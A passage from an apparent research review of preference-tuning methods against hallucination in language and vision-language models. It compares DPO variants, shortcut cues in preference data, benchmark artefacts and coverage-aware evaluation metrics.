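| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7 | 47.1 | 51.8 |

ACPO did better in three of the four comparisons, even though FactAlign had trained on labels from the method that scored the test. Both methods used LongFact questions and also improved biographies. ACPO's average gain in percentage points was slightly larger on biographies, but its gain as a share of errors was larger on LongFact for both models. The tuned Phi-3 Mini also made about a quarter fewer claims, so shorter answers may explain some of its improvement.

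### Long and short answers together

Yuan and colleagues' finding that short answers got worse needs to be retested on newer models, but studies that train on long answers often test only long ones. According to *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), earlier work had not systematically examined how preference tuning carries over to new domains. That study covers summarisation, helpfulness and safety, so it leaves that question open for factual accuracy.

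*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of accuracy, but the researchers also trained on both. They used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers during training, so there were no fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer.

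On TriviaQA, which supplied training questions, Qwen3-4B's share of correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. On SimpleQA, a harder benchmark that wasn't part of the training data, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and correct answers fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model declined to answer more often on both benchmarks but became more accurate only on TriviaQA. SimpleQA may be too hard for a model of this size to improve on.

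The tuned model was also cautious with long answers, declining about 30% of the biography requests, although its training had rewarded declining only on short questions. In a separate experiment, whether the model declined depended on the prompt. Half of the training prompts told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang, Yang and colleagues removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

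Two studies from 2026 compare preference-tuning methods on data unlike their training data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports that standard DPO lowered Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 47.2%, while a version with factual supervision raised it to 58.5%. The gain is sizeable, but the result is for a single model.

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares DPO with ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over three models, DPO was 0.6 points ahead on data like the training set and 0.4 points behind on eleven other datasets. This pattern fits the matching account, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

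### Separating the scorer, the topic and the source of the answers

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2025) varied several kinds of match separately. Its method labels each sentence of the model's answers as correct or incorrect, then trains only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. The labels come from ANAH-v2, a model trained to find hallucinations in answers to the study's set of questions. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics.

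The test answers were scored with both FActScore and ANAH-v2, the model that built the preference pairs. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 77.5% according to ANAH-v2, but only from 19.4% to 25.6% according to FActScore. For the same questions and the same tuned model, errors fell by 56% on ANAH-v2 and by 8% on FActScore. FActScore may understate the gain, since it can mark a true fact as unsupported when Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Even so, anyone who saw only the ANAH-v2 score would probably overestimate the improvement.

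On biographies, a different task, the FActScore result rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, which removed 13% of the errors. With the same scorer, the gain was no larger on the matched test, which resembled the training questions, than on biographies. The headline gains look concentrated on the matched test (28 points, against 9 on biographies) because the two tests used different scorers.

Gu and colleagues also compared two scorers for building the pairs, using ordinary DPO. When ANAH-v2 scored the test, training on pairs built with ANAH-v2 produced a gain of 19.3 points, compared with 7.6 for pairs built with FActScore. When FActScore scored the test, the ANAH-v2 pairs still produced a slightly larger gain, 4.0 points compared with 3.2. If the only thing that mattered was using the same scorer to build the pairs and score the test, the FActScore pairs should have produced the larger gain on that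 test. The ANAH-v2 pairs probably did better partly because ANAH-v2 labels these answers more accurately.

The topics of the training data mattered less. Gu and colleagues split them into a half closer to the test topics and a half further away, measuring closeness with the model's own internal representations. On ANAH-v2, training on the closer half gave a score of 73.4%, and training on the further half gave 68.9%. Most of the gain over the untuned model's 49.2% therefore didn't depend on similar topics. When they used other models to measure closeness, the difference between the halves shrank to less than 1 point.

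Finally, they kept the questions fixed and changed where the answers in the pairs came from:

| Source of the answers in the pairs | Accuracy, ANAH-v2 (%) | Accuracy, FActScore (%) | Sentences written in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned model* | 49.2 | 19.4 | 937 |
| The model in training | 77.5 | 25.6 | 709 |
| Another model, InternLM2-7B | 59.4 | 21.3 | 716 |
| The model in training, with a reference document for the chosen answers only | 39.4 | 16.2 | 2,224 |

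Both scorers ranked the three sources in the same order. Training on pairs from another model removed about a third as many errors as training on the model's own pairs, even though the topic, task and scoring were the same. This agrees with Nam and Jeong's finding that image-and-text models gain more from pairs they wrote themselves.

The last row is the clearest sign of a shortcut. The model had a document to consult when it wrote the chosen answers, which should have improved them, but training on them made it less accurate. It also wrote more than twice as many sentences, and most of them were wrong. A likely explanation is that the document made the chosen answers longer and more detailed, and the model learned to write that way without a document to draw on. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the prompts for the chosen and rejected answers, which fits this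 explanation. The rejected answers were still the model's own unaided attempts, so the harm came from how they differed from the chosen ones.

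## Finding out what the pairs teach besides accuracy

Before tuning a model, researchers can look for side effects like the longer answers in Gu and colleagues' last experiment by testing which features separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

### An example with two features

Suppose a training set contains ten pairs of biographies. In every pair, the chosen answer is plain in style and the rejected one is flowery. The chosen answer is also more accurate in eight pairs. In the other two, the labels are wrong and the rejected answer is more accurate.

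A simple model scores each answer with two weights. It adds $w_s$ if the answer is plain and $w_a$ if it is the more accurate of the two. The chosen answer's margin over the rejected one is then $w_s + w_a$ in eight pairs and $w_s - w_a$ in two. Putting these margins into the logistic loss that DPO uses gives

$$L = -0.8\,\log\sigma(w_s + w_a) \;-\; 0.2\,\log\sigma(w_s - w_a)$$

Both weights start at zero, where every pair affects them equally strongly. All ten pairs raise the style weight, while eight raise the accuracy weight and two lower it, so the accuracy weight at first grows only 60% as fast as the style weight. Each pair's effect then weakens as its margin widens. The table assumes very small training steps and measures the amount of training as the number of steps times the step size.

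| Amount of training | Style weight | Accuracy weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

The accuracy weight levels off at about 0.7, where the two mislabelled pairs balance the other eight, but the style weight keeps growing. Style alone can bring the loss as close to zero as we like, compared with a minimum of 0.50 for accuracy alone. If those two pairs were ties on accuracy instead, the accuracy weight would also keep growing, but more and more slowly relative to the style weight.

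When two biographies are in the same style, the trained model still scores the more accurate one higher. But after 10 units of training, it gives an accurate, flowery biography 0.68 and a less accurate, plain one 1.98. This model would get every pair right on a test built like its training set, and every pair wrong on a test where the accurate answers were all flowery and the others plain. A score far below chance on someone else's pairs therefore suggests that the model relies on a feature that, in those pairs, goes with the less accurate answer.

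A real model may learn more about style than accuracy, even if both distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones equally well. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Devil Is in the Details* that models learn the easiest features first, and that cues in the text are easier to learn than the many fine details of an image.

### Reward models that prefer the wrong answer

Amirloo and colleagues found scores far below chance in real preference data. They trained reward models, which learn from pairs to score single answers, on POVID (inserted mistakes), RLHF-V (human corrections) and VLFeedback (ranked answers). The table shows how often each reward model preferred the chosen answer in pairs it had not trained on, where chance is 50%.

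| Base model | Training pairs | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) | VLFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | **99** | 24 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V | 12 | **86** | 52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | 61 | 54 | **81** |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID | **99** | 34 | 59 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID and RLHF-V | **97** | **68** | 63 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | VLFeedback | 76 | 53 | **82** |

For LLaVA-1.5, the three data sets form a balanced grid. Accuracy averages 88.7% on matched pairs and 43.2% on unmatched ones, so the matched excess is 45.5 points. A reward model that had learned to check answers against the image should have done well on all three sets, since the preferred answer in each has fewer mistakes.

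The model trained on RLHF-V did worst, scoring 12% on POVID. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 88%, slightly more than its 86% on RLHF-V itself. So it had learned something that separates POVID's preferred answers from its rejected ones very well, but it usually chose the rejected ones.

Amirloo and colleagues suspect that these reward models learned to tell original answers from edited ones. In POVID the original answer is chosen and the edited version is rejected, while in RLHF-V the reverse is true. A model that learned from POVID to prefer unedited text would choose the uncorrected answer in RLHF-V, and a model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer edited text would choose the answer containing GPT-4V's mistakes in POVID.

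To test this idea, they trained on both sets together, so that whether an answer had been edited no longer predicted whether it was chosen. With LLaVA-1.6, accuracy on RLHF-V rose from 34% to 68%, and accuracy on POVID fell by only 2 points. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the model had now seen RLHF-V pairs in training and could have learned a separate cue for each set. VLFeedback is the more informative test because neither training set resembles it, and accuracy on it rose only from 59% to 63%.

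The shortcut caused problems in reinforcement learning with the reward models. With the POVID reward model, the answers collapsed during training. Training with the VLFeedback reward model was stable, but the results didn't reliably beat ordinary DPO.

### The same data sets in DPO

A data set with a strong shortcut can still be useful for DPO. Amirloo and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 pairs from each set. They scored MMHal-Bench answers from 0 to 6 with a judge that is given the image, because they had found errors in the usual text-only grading. LLaVA-Bench tests open conversation, and MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning.

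| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned* | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| POVID | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 |
| RLHF-V | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 |
| VLFeedback | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 |

POVID scored best on POPE and worst on MMHal-Bench, while RLHF-V scored best on MMHal-Bench and worst on POPE. VLFeedback scored best on LLaVA-Bench. If a paper had used only one of these benchmarks, its choice of benchmark would have determined which of the three construction methods looked best.

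The POVID result also shows the limits of the reward-model test. A reward model trained on POVID pairs learned almost nothing that carried over to RLHF-V, yet tuning on the same pairs improved POPE by 1.8 points and MMHal-Bench by 0.18. Either DPO learned something from these pairs that the reward model didn't, or the gains came from something other than the contrast between the answers.

### Prompts and images as a rival explanation

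The three data sets differ in their prompts, images and chosen answers as well as in their rejected answers. Amirloo and colleagues separated these differences by starting from VLFeedback and changing one part at a time. GPT-4 wrote the corrupted answers by adding plausible mistakes to the chosen ones. Every row of this table again uses 5,000 pairs.

| Rejected answers | Prompts and images | Chosen answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
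|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked | Nine data sets | Twelve models | 86.3 | 3.00 | 43.2 |
| Corrupted | Nine data sets | Twelve models | 85.6 | 3.33 | 38.0 |
| Corrupted | LLaVA's training data | Twelve models | 87.6 | 2.96 | 41.5 |
| Corrupted | LLaVA's training data | GPT-4V only | 86.8 | 3.02 | 40.1 |
| Corrupted | LLaVA's training data | LLaVA-1.5 only | 87.5 | 3.01 | 42.2 |

With everything else unchanged, replacing the lower-ranked answers with corrupted ones raised the MMHal-Bench score by 0.33 but lowered POPE by 0.7 points and MM-Vet by 5.2. Switching to prompts and images from LLaVA's own training data lowered MMHal-Bench by 0.37 and raised POPE by 2.0 points. On these two hallucination tests, the choice of prompts and images mattered at least as much as how the rejected answers were built.

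LLaVA's training data and POPE both use COCO photographs, which may explain part of the POPE gain. Small differences between rows mean little, because Amirloo and colleagues searched over training settings and reported the best result for each method.

Two other experiments removed the data sets' answers altogether. In the first, they ran reinforcement learning on POVID's prompts and images with the VLFeedback reward model. The tuned model never saw POVID's chosen or rejected answers, but its results looked like those of DPO on POVID:

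| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all of POVID | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, POVID prompts, VLFeedback reward model | 87.5 | 3.09 | 80.2 | 40.5 |
| DPO on all of VLFeedback | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 43.9 |

In the second, the model wrote new answers during training and a larger LLaVA model ranked them. One run used POVID's prompts and images, and another used RLHF-V's. POVID's again gave the better POPE score (86.5 against 85.4) and RLHF-V's the better MMHal-Bench score (3.27 against 2.94). The POPE gap shrank from 4.2 points with the original answers to 1.1, while the MMHal-Bench gap grew.

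These results support a serious alternative to any explanation based on rejected answers. When two papers use different data sets and report different patterns of gains, the prompts and images may account for much of the difference. A comparison of construction methods therefore needs to use the same prompts and images throughout.

### Testing the pairs without the image

Another check is to hide the image from the reward model and see whether it can still pick the chosen answer. Li, Wen and colleagues did this with the same three data sets and a different base model, InternVL2-8B. Each score in the table is for held-out pairs from the same data set the reward model was trained on.

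| Reward model | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in training and test | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Image in training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No image at all | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing the images lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Hsieh and colleagues found something similar on older tests for CLIP, where text-only models beat models given the photographs.

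A high score without the image isn't enough to prove a shortcut, because a text-only model can have good reason to reject some false statements as implausible. But knowledge of what is plausible should carry over to other data sets, and the text-only models did poorly on pairs from the other two sets. The models with images also did worse on those pairs. Their average accuracy dropped from 91.4% on their own kind of pair to 68.1% on the others, and the model trained on POVID fell from 100% to 47.8% on one of the other sets. That drop is smaller than the one Amirloo and colleagues found, and 47.8% is close to chance rather than far below it, so the strength of the reversal seems to depend on the base model.

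Li, Wen and colleagues tested whether the models with images relied on the same text cues. They split the pairs from the other data sets into those that the text-only model got right and those it got wrong. The models with images were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group. This gap should have been much smaller if they had been relying on the image.

A stricter version of this check hides the images during DPO itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, trained Bunny, a small model, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs with and without the images. The model trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. Ordinary DPO raised the score only a little, from 2.11 to 2.28, but this gain evidently did not depend on seeing the images in training.

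### Length, fluency and other visible cues

Simple features of the pairs, such as answer length, are also worth measuring directly. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Choosing the shorter answer would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time on POVID but only about one-third of the time on RLHF-V. Length is one cue that could produce the reversal Amirloo and colleagues found.

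Length alone can't explain the 99.5%, though, since a length rule scores far lower. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test pairs by length, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. In POVID, they traced another cue to GPT-4V's habit of adding descriptive details the question hadn't asked for. When they slightly reworded both answers in one such pair, the reward models failed to prefer the chosen answer, with or without images.

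To check fluency, an analyst can ask a language model to rate both answers in every pair without seeing the image, as Hsieh and colleagues did for false captions. If the rejected answers get consistently lower ratings, the model being trained could learn to avoid awkward text instead of false text. Reading a sample of pairs also helps. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that when a model answered from a very noisy image, it often complained that the image was blurry. A model could learn to reject such answers from the complaint alone.

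One comparison kept the prompts and chosen answers the same and built the rejected answers either from noisy images or by masking the model's attention to the image. Both methods gave almost the same POPE score. But on MMHal-Bench, the model scored 2.48 with noisy images and 2.71 with masking, compared with 2.75 before tuning.

In a side experiment, they made the cue as obvious as possible by adding remarks such as "This response is factually incorrect" to the rejected answers. Performance dropped, as it did when a weaker language model wrote less convincing mistakes. They give no figures for either drop, but the direction matches the two-feature example, in which accuracy adds little when the cue is perfect.

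### Text benchmarks that simple rules can solve

Researchers have run similar tests on text benchmarks by hiding the question. If a simple rule still finds the true answer, a tuned model could score higher by learning that rule.

TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of multiple-choice TruthfulQA items with the question hidden. Each item has only one correct option, so two options that mean the same thing, for example, must both be wrong. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, and picked its false answers by hand to match the true ones in format and length where possible.

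That reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies a basic classifier to the two-option version, using six features of an answer's text: whether it opens with a negation, the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the number of words, their average length and the variety of vocabulary. Without access to the questions, the classifier reached 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation was the strongest cue. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers.

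*HaluEval*, a benchmark for recognising hallucinations, is much easier to solve this way. ChatGPT wrote its false answers (*HaluEval*, 2023). On its question-answering part, the same six features rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one 97.3% of the time (an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.715 for TruthfulQA). The main cue is length.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers also tend to be longer when a model answers questions normally, so length is not just a by-product of how ChatGPT wrote those answers. The paper also found that simple length statistics often detect hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods. Balancing a benchmark by length therefore removes a shortcut, but also a feature that is associated with errors in normal use.

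A benchmark can contain shortcuts that models don't use. TruthfulQA's developers say their tests in 2021 and 2022 suggested that models weren't relying on them much, but they warn that newer models and training methods might. Preference tuning on answers like TruthfulQA's could teach a model these shortcuts, so some of *GRATH*'s gain on the benchmark could come from features such as an opening negation.

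*Judging by the Cover* provides two ways to find out. One is a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs, on which the six features do little better than chance. On this set, 14 models rank in much the same order as on the full set. The other is a set of 131 questions about misconceptions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer hedges or opens with "No". A Llama-3.2-3B classifier trained on the full benchmark got 26.7% right on the reversed set. Training on the cleaned pairs raised this to 45.0%, which is still below one half, so the cleaning probably left some cues in place.

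### Giving less weight to easy pairs

If some pairs are easy to get right for the wrong reason, training can give them less weight. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only reward model alongside the main one and gave more weight to the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. The main model's average accuracy on the other data sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. This is direct evidence that the model relied less on cues specific to one data set, but it concerns a reward model's choices, not how often a tuned model hallucinates.

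Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, apply a similar idea to DPO. They call a pair easy if two existing models clearly favour the chosen answer. CLIP measures how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA measures how probable each answer is given the image and the question. They combine the two gaps into a factor $\hat\beta$, which ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest, and multiply the usual DPO margin $m$ by it:

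$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\hat\beta\, m), \qquad \text{pull of a pair} = \hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\, m)$$

At the start of training, when $m$ is 0, the easiest pair gets twice as much weight as the hardest. Once both margins pass about 0.88, the easiest pair gets less weight than the hardest. The method thus lets training finish with easy pairs sooner instead of giving them less weight throughout.

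Qiu and colleagues trained on the pairs from BPO, one of the earlier methods that Fu and colleagues compared. GQA and SEED-Bench are general tests of visual understanding.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hallucinated descriptions, AMBER (%) | POPE F1 | GQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned* | 36.4 | 85.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.7 | 84.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 85.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

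DA-DPO reduced hallucination more than ordinary DPO and avoided most of the damage to general ability. However, the ordinary DPO scores in this comparison come from BPO's released model, so the large losses may partly reflect different training settings. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the two methods differed little in GQA accuracy, with 61.5% for DA-DPO and 60.9% for DPO. They differed more on hallucination, which appeared in 32.2% of AMBER descriptions after DA-DPO and 45.7% after DPO.

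Whether easy pairs cause the trouble is less clear. Dropping the easiest half of the pairs raised ordinary DPO's GQA score to 56.3% but lowered its SEED-Bench score to 52.2%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a separate model on each quarter of the data. When they sorted pairs by CLIP's gap, the model trained on the hardest quarter hallucinated in 41.3% of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 52.7% for the easiest quarter. When they sorted by LLaVA's gap, the rates were 46.7% for the hardest quarter and 46.3% for the easiest, so difficulty made no consistent difference.

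An easy pair in this sense doesn't necessarily contain a shortcut. CLIP may favour the chosen answer because the rejected one describes the image badly, a difference the model should learn. A pair whose chosen answer can be identified from a stylistic cue could still count as hard if neither scoring model responds to that cue. The text-only model that Li, Wen and colleagues used suits the problem better, but nobody seems to have combined it with DPO and measured hallucination on several kinds of benchmark.

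### Bringing the answers closer to the model's own

If a model can tell the two answers apart by who wrote them, making both resemble its own writing should help. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, give a different argument for the same step. The objective behind DPO penalises the tuned model for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a sum over possible answers:

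$$D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If the reference model gives a corrected answer almost no probability, the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's becomes very large once the tuned model makes that answer much more likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can't learn such an answer, however good it is.

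Their method, OPA-DPO, adds a step before preference tuning. It fine-tunes the model on the model's own answers, as corrected by GPT-4V, and on good answers from an existing data set, so that the model gives both a high probability. The fine-tuned model then serves as the reference for DPO. The table gives the percentage of answers with hallucinations after training on 4,800 examples.

| Training | AMBER, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 7B | Object HalBench, 13B |
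|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned LLaVA-1.5* | 34.7 | 31.8 | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning step only | 23.2 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| Preference tuning only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

Using both steps gave by far the best results. But on AMBER with the 7B model, each step alone removed about 12 points and the two together removed 23, roughly what we would expect if they helped independently. Preference tuning clearly worked there without the fine-tuning step. The 13B results support the argument better, since preference tuning alone removed only 4 points on AMBER and both steps together removed 19, more than the sum of their separate effects.

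Yang and colleagues also checked 200 heavily corrected answers. The model's probability of producing these answers hardly changed under ordinary DPO but rose clearly under OPA-DPO. So ordinary DPO may have reduced hallucination mainly by making the rejected answers less likely.

The evidence that models learn more from text close to their own is fairly strong, since Nam and Jeong found the same pattern with other methods, as did Gu and colleagues. The evidence that using such text removes shortcuts is weaker, because Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a text-only model could tell their preferred answers from the rejected ones. The gains from OPA-DPO were also narrow. Khayatan and colleagues found that it helped much less with false assumptions than with captions.

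### Contrasting images that differ in one detail

The last remedy is to add pairs that differ only in the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues add such pairs to DPO, with the original image as the chosen one and a crop showing less of the relevant content as the rejected one. Both sides have the same text, so the model can only tell them apart by the image. With these pairs and a term that keeps the chosen answer likely, Bunny's MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.96, compared with 2.28 for ordinary DPO.

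Shortcuts can then appear in the images instead. Several methods use an image generator to make the second picture, which often differs from the original in style and background. Deng, Zou and colleagues point out in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) that a model can succeed by noticing these broad differences, without looking at the detail in question.

To prevent this, they edit one detail of the original photograph and make the smallest matching change to the answer. They produced 19,453 examples from Liu and colleagues' data. The edited images averaged 94.7 out of 100 in CLIP similarity to the originals, compared with 72.9 for generated images. In their training method, IC-VCO, they give the model both images together and specify which one to describe. During training, the model picked the right answer less often with edited images than with generated ones, which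 suggests that the edits removed some easy cues.

Deng and colleagues used six methods, including IC-VCO and ordinary DPO, to train two base models on both kinds of data. Edited data gave the higher overall score in all twelve comparisons, but by only 0.08 to 1.23 points. IC-VCO did best in every setting. It scored 63.35 on the first base model with edited data, compared with 62.11 for the next best method and 59.14 for the untuned model.

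The averages hide a clear difference between types of error. This table shows how AMBER's yes/no scores changed, on average over the six methods, when edited data replaced generated data:

| AMBER questions about | Share of the edits (%) | Change, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave (points) | Change, LLaVA-OneVision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object exists | 41 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Attributes | 55 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
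| Relations between objects | 4 | −2.4 | −0.6 |

Scores for object existence rose with every method on both models. Scores for relations fell with all six methods on the first model and with three of the six on the second. Deng and colleagues suggest that IC-VCO's mixed results on relations may be due to the small number of relation edits, which would fit the idea that models improve mainly on the errors their pairs cover. But attributes made up more than half of the edits, and attribute scores barely rose on the first model and fell with every method on the second.

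The images may not be responsible for all of the improvement. Ordinary DPO compares answers, not images, but its object-existence score on the first model rose 6.4 points with the edited data, more than any other method's. The answers in the edited data are also more closely matched, which may have helped as much as the closer match between the images.

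## Ruling out shorter answers, answer bias and scoring errors

A tuned model can also score better on a hallucination benchmark by mentioning fewer objects or answering "no" more often, without any improvement in its perception or knowledge. Scoring errors caused by wrong labels or a poorly informed judge can create or hide a gain of a few points.

### How shorter captions lower the score

If each object a model names has an independent 0.14 probability of being wrong, a caption that names $n$ objects contains at least one error with probability $1 - 0.86^n$. A model that only cut its captions from seven objects to three would therefore lower its share of hallucinated captions from 65% to 36%, a relative reduction of 44%.

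The per-object rate protects against this only if every object is equally risky, in which case it would stay at 14%. Suppose instead that the model is wrong 5% of the time about four of the seven objects and 26% of the time about the other three, which also averages 14%. If it stops naming the three doubtful ones, its per-object rate falls to 5% and its share of hallucinated captions falls from 67% to 19%. It also loses 37% of the correct objects it used to name. Knowing which objects to leave out is useful, but the model hasn't become more accurate about any of them.

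### Coverage before and after tuning

Coverage shows how much a model leaves out. Compagnoni and colleagues report it on AMBER for CHAIR-DPO and several other methods. The last column below is a rough estimate of what the hallucination rate would be if tuning had changed only the number of objects named. The estimate is $1-(1-h)^{c'/c}$, where $h$ is the untuned model's hallucination rate and $c$ and $c'$ are coverage before and after tuning. It assumes that errors are independent and that the number of objects named changes in proportion to coverage.

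| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | Coverage (%) | Answers with hallucinations (%) | Estimate from coverage alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned* | 51.7 | 35.0 | |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 48.7 | 18.4 | 33 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 46.6 | 14.7 | 32 |
| mDPO | 52.4 | 24.5 | 35 |
| MFPO | 55.7 | 22.5 | 37 |
| REVERSE | 26.9 | 10.2 | 20 |

CHAIR-DPO's strongest setting lowered coverage by about a tenth, from 51.7% to 46.6%. Leaving out objects at random would explain only about 3 of the 20 points by which hallucination fell, but leaving out doubtful objects could explain much more. If the model dropped about 14 of every 100 objects it used to name, and roughly a third of the dropped objects were false, that would account for both the lower coverage and the fall in the per-object hallucination rate from 7.6% to 3.0%. So we can't tell from coverage whether CHAIR-DPO improved the model's perception or made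 it more cautious. Asking the tuned model directly about the objects it dropped would help distinguish the two.

The trade-off between hallucination and coverage also gets worse as training moves the model further from its starting point. Going from the untuned model to β = 0.5 removed 5.5 points of hallucination for each point of coverage lost, but going from β = 0.5 to β = 0.2 removed only 1.8.

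Losing coverage isn't inevitable. It rose with mDPO and MFPO, which both add preferences between images.

REVERSE is a more extreme case, though it doesn't use preference tuning. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to mark doubtful phrases as it writes. When the probability of that mark passes a threshold, the model goes back and tries again. The row above uses the strict threshold, where omission alone could explain about three-fifths of the gain. At a looser threshold, coverage was 52.2%, slightly above the untuned model's, but hallucinations still appeared in 30.4% of answers, compared with 36.4% for the untuned model. Because the threshold can affect both coverage and hallucination so much, results at several settings are more informative than only the result with the lowest hallucination rate.

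### A score that combines errors and omissions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, revised the usual evaluation because they suspected that many methods were lowering hallucination by making answers less informative. Their own method, also called OViP, samples new answers throughout training and has an image generator draw what the rejected answer describes. For AMBER's descriptions, they combine the per-object CHAIR score with coverage $C$ in an F1 score:

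$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C}, \qquad P = 100 - \text{CHAIR}$$

They calculate a similar F1 for Object HalBench, and they replace MMHal-Bench's text-only judge with GPT-4o.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR, AMBER (%) | Coverage, AMBER (%) | F1, AMBER | Hallucinated answers, Object HalBench (%) | F1, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned* | 7.1 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 51.4 | 72.4 |
| HA-DPO | 5.6 | 49.4 | 64.9 | 37.2 | 73.8 |
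| HALVA | 5.7 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 43.4 | 76.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.1 | 49.8 | 65.8 | 9.4 | 69.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.4 | 45.2 | 61.8 | 6.4 | 63.3 |
| OViP, two passes | 4.0 | 51.6 | 67.1 | 29.5 | 74.2 |

Ranking the methods by F1 nearly reverses their ranking by hallucination reduction. OPA-DPO has the fewest false objects but the lowest F1 on both benchmarks, while HALVA has the highest F1 and one of the smallest reductions in hallucination.

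This doesn't make HALVA the better method for every purpose, because F1 sets a particular trade-off between coverage and false objects. Near the untuned model's scores, one point of coverage changes AMBER's F1 about 3.5 times as much as one point of CHAIR. OPA-DPO removed two-thirds of the false objects and lost a tenth of the coverage, which many users would accept. Liu, Wang and colleagues justify the emphasis on coverage by arguing that omitting a visible object amounts to denying that it is there. That seems too strong, since giving a short description doesn't imply that it is complete.

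Their overall index is harder to defend. It divides each method's gain on five benchmarks by OViP's gain and adds up the results, so OViP always scores 10. A benchmark on which OViP improved little therefore counts heavily. OPA-DPO improved on three of the five benchmarks but gets −5.6 overall, because its loss on Object HalBench's F1, where OViP gained only 1.8 points, contributes −10.3. The separate columns give a fairer comparison.

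In another of their results, DPO on existing pairs lowered coverage from 50.0% to 48.9%, but coverage stayed above 50% when the model sampled new pairs, including the rejected answers, throughout training.

### Keeping the two answers the same length

Training can also reduce the problem at its source. More accurate answers tend to be shorter, simply because they leave out false statements. If researchers choose pairs by accuracy alone, the chosen answer will often be the shorter one, and DPO can learn to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose work on long answers found gains across many topics, therefore limited the difference in length. They sampled ten answers per question and took the pair with the largest gap in factual precision, subject to two conditions:

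$$\text{precision}_{\text{chosen}} - \text{precision}_{\text{rejected}} > 0.1, \qquad \left|1 - \frac{l_{\text{chosen}}}{l_{\text{rejected}}}\right| \le 0.1$$

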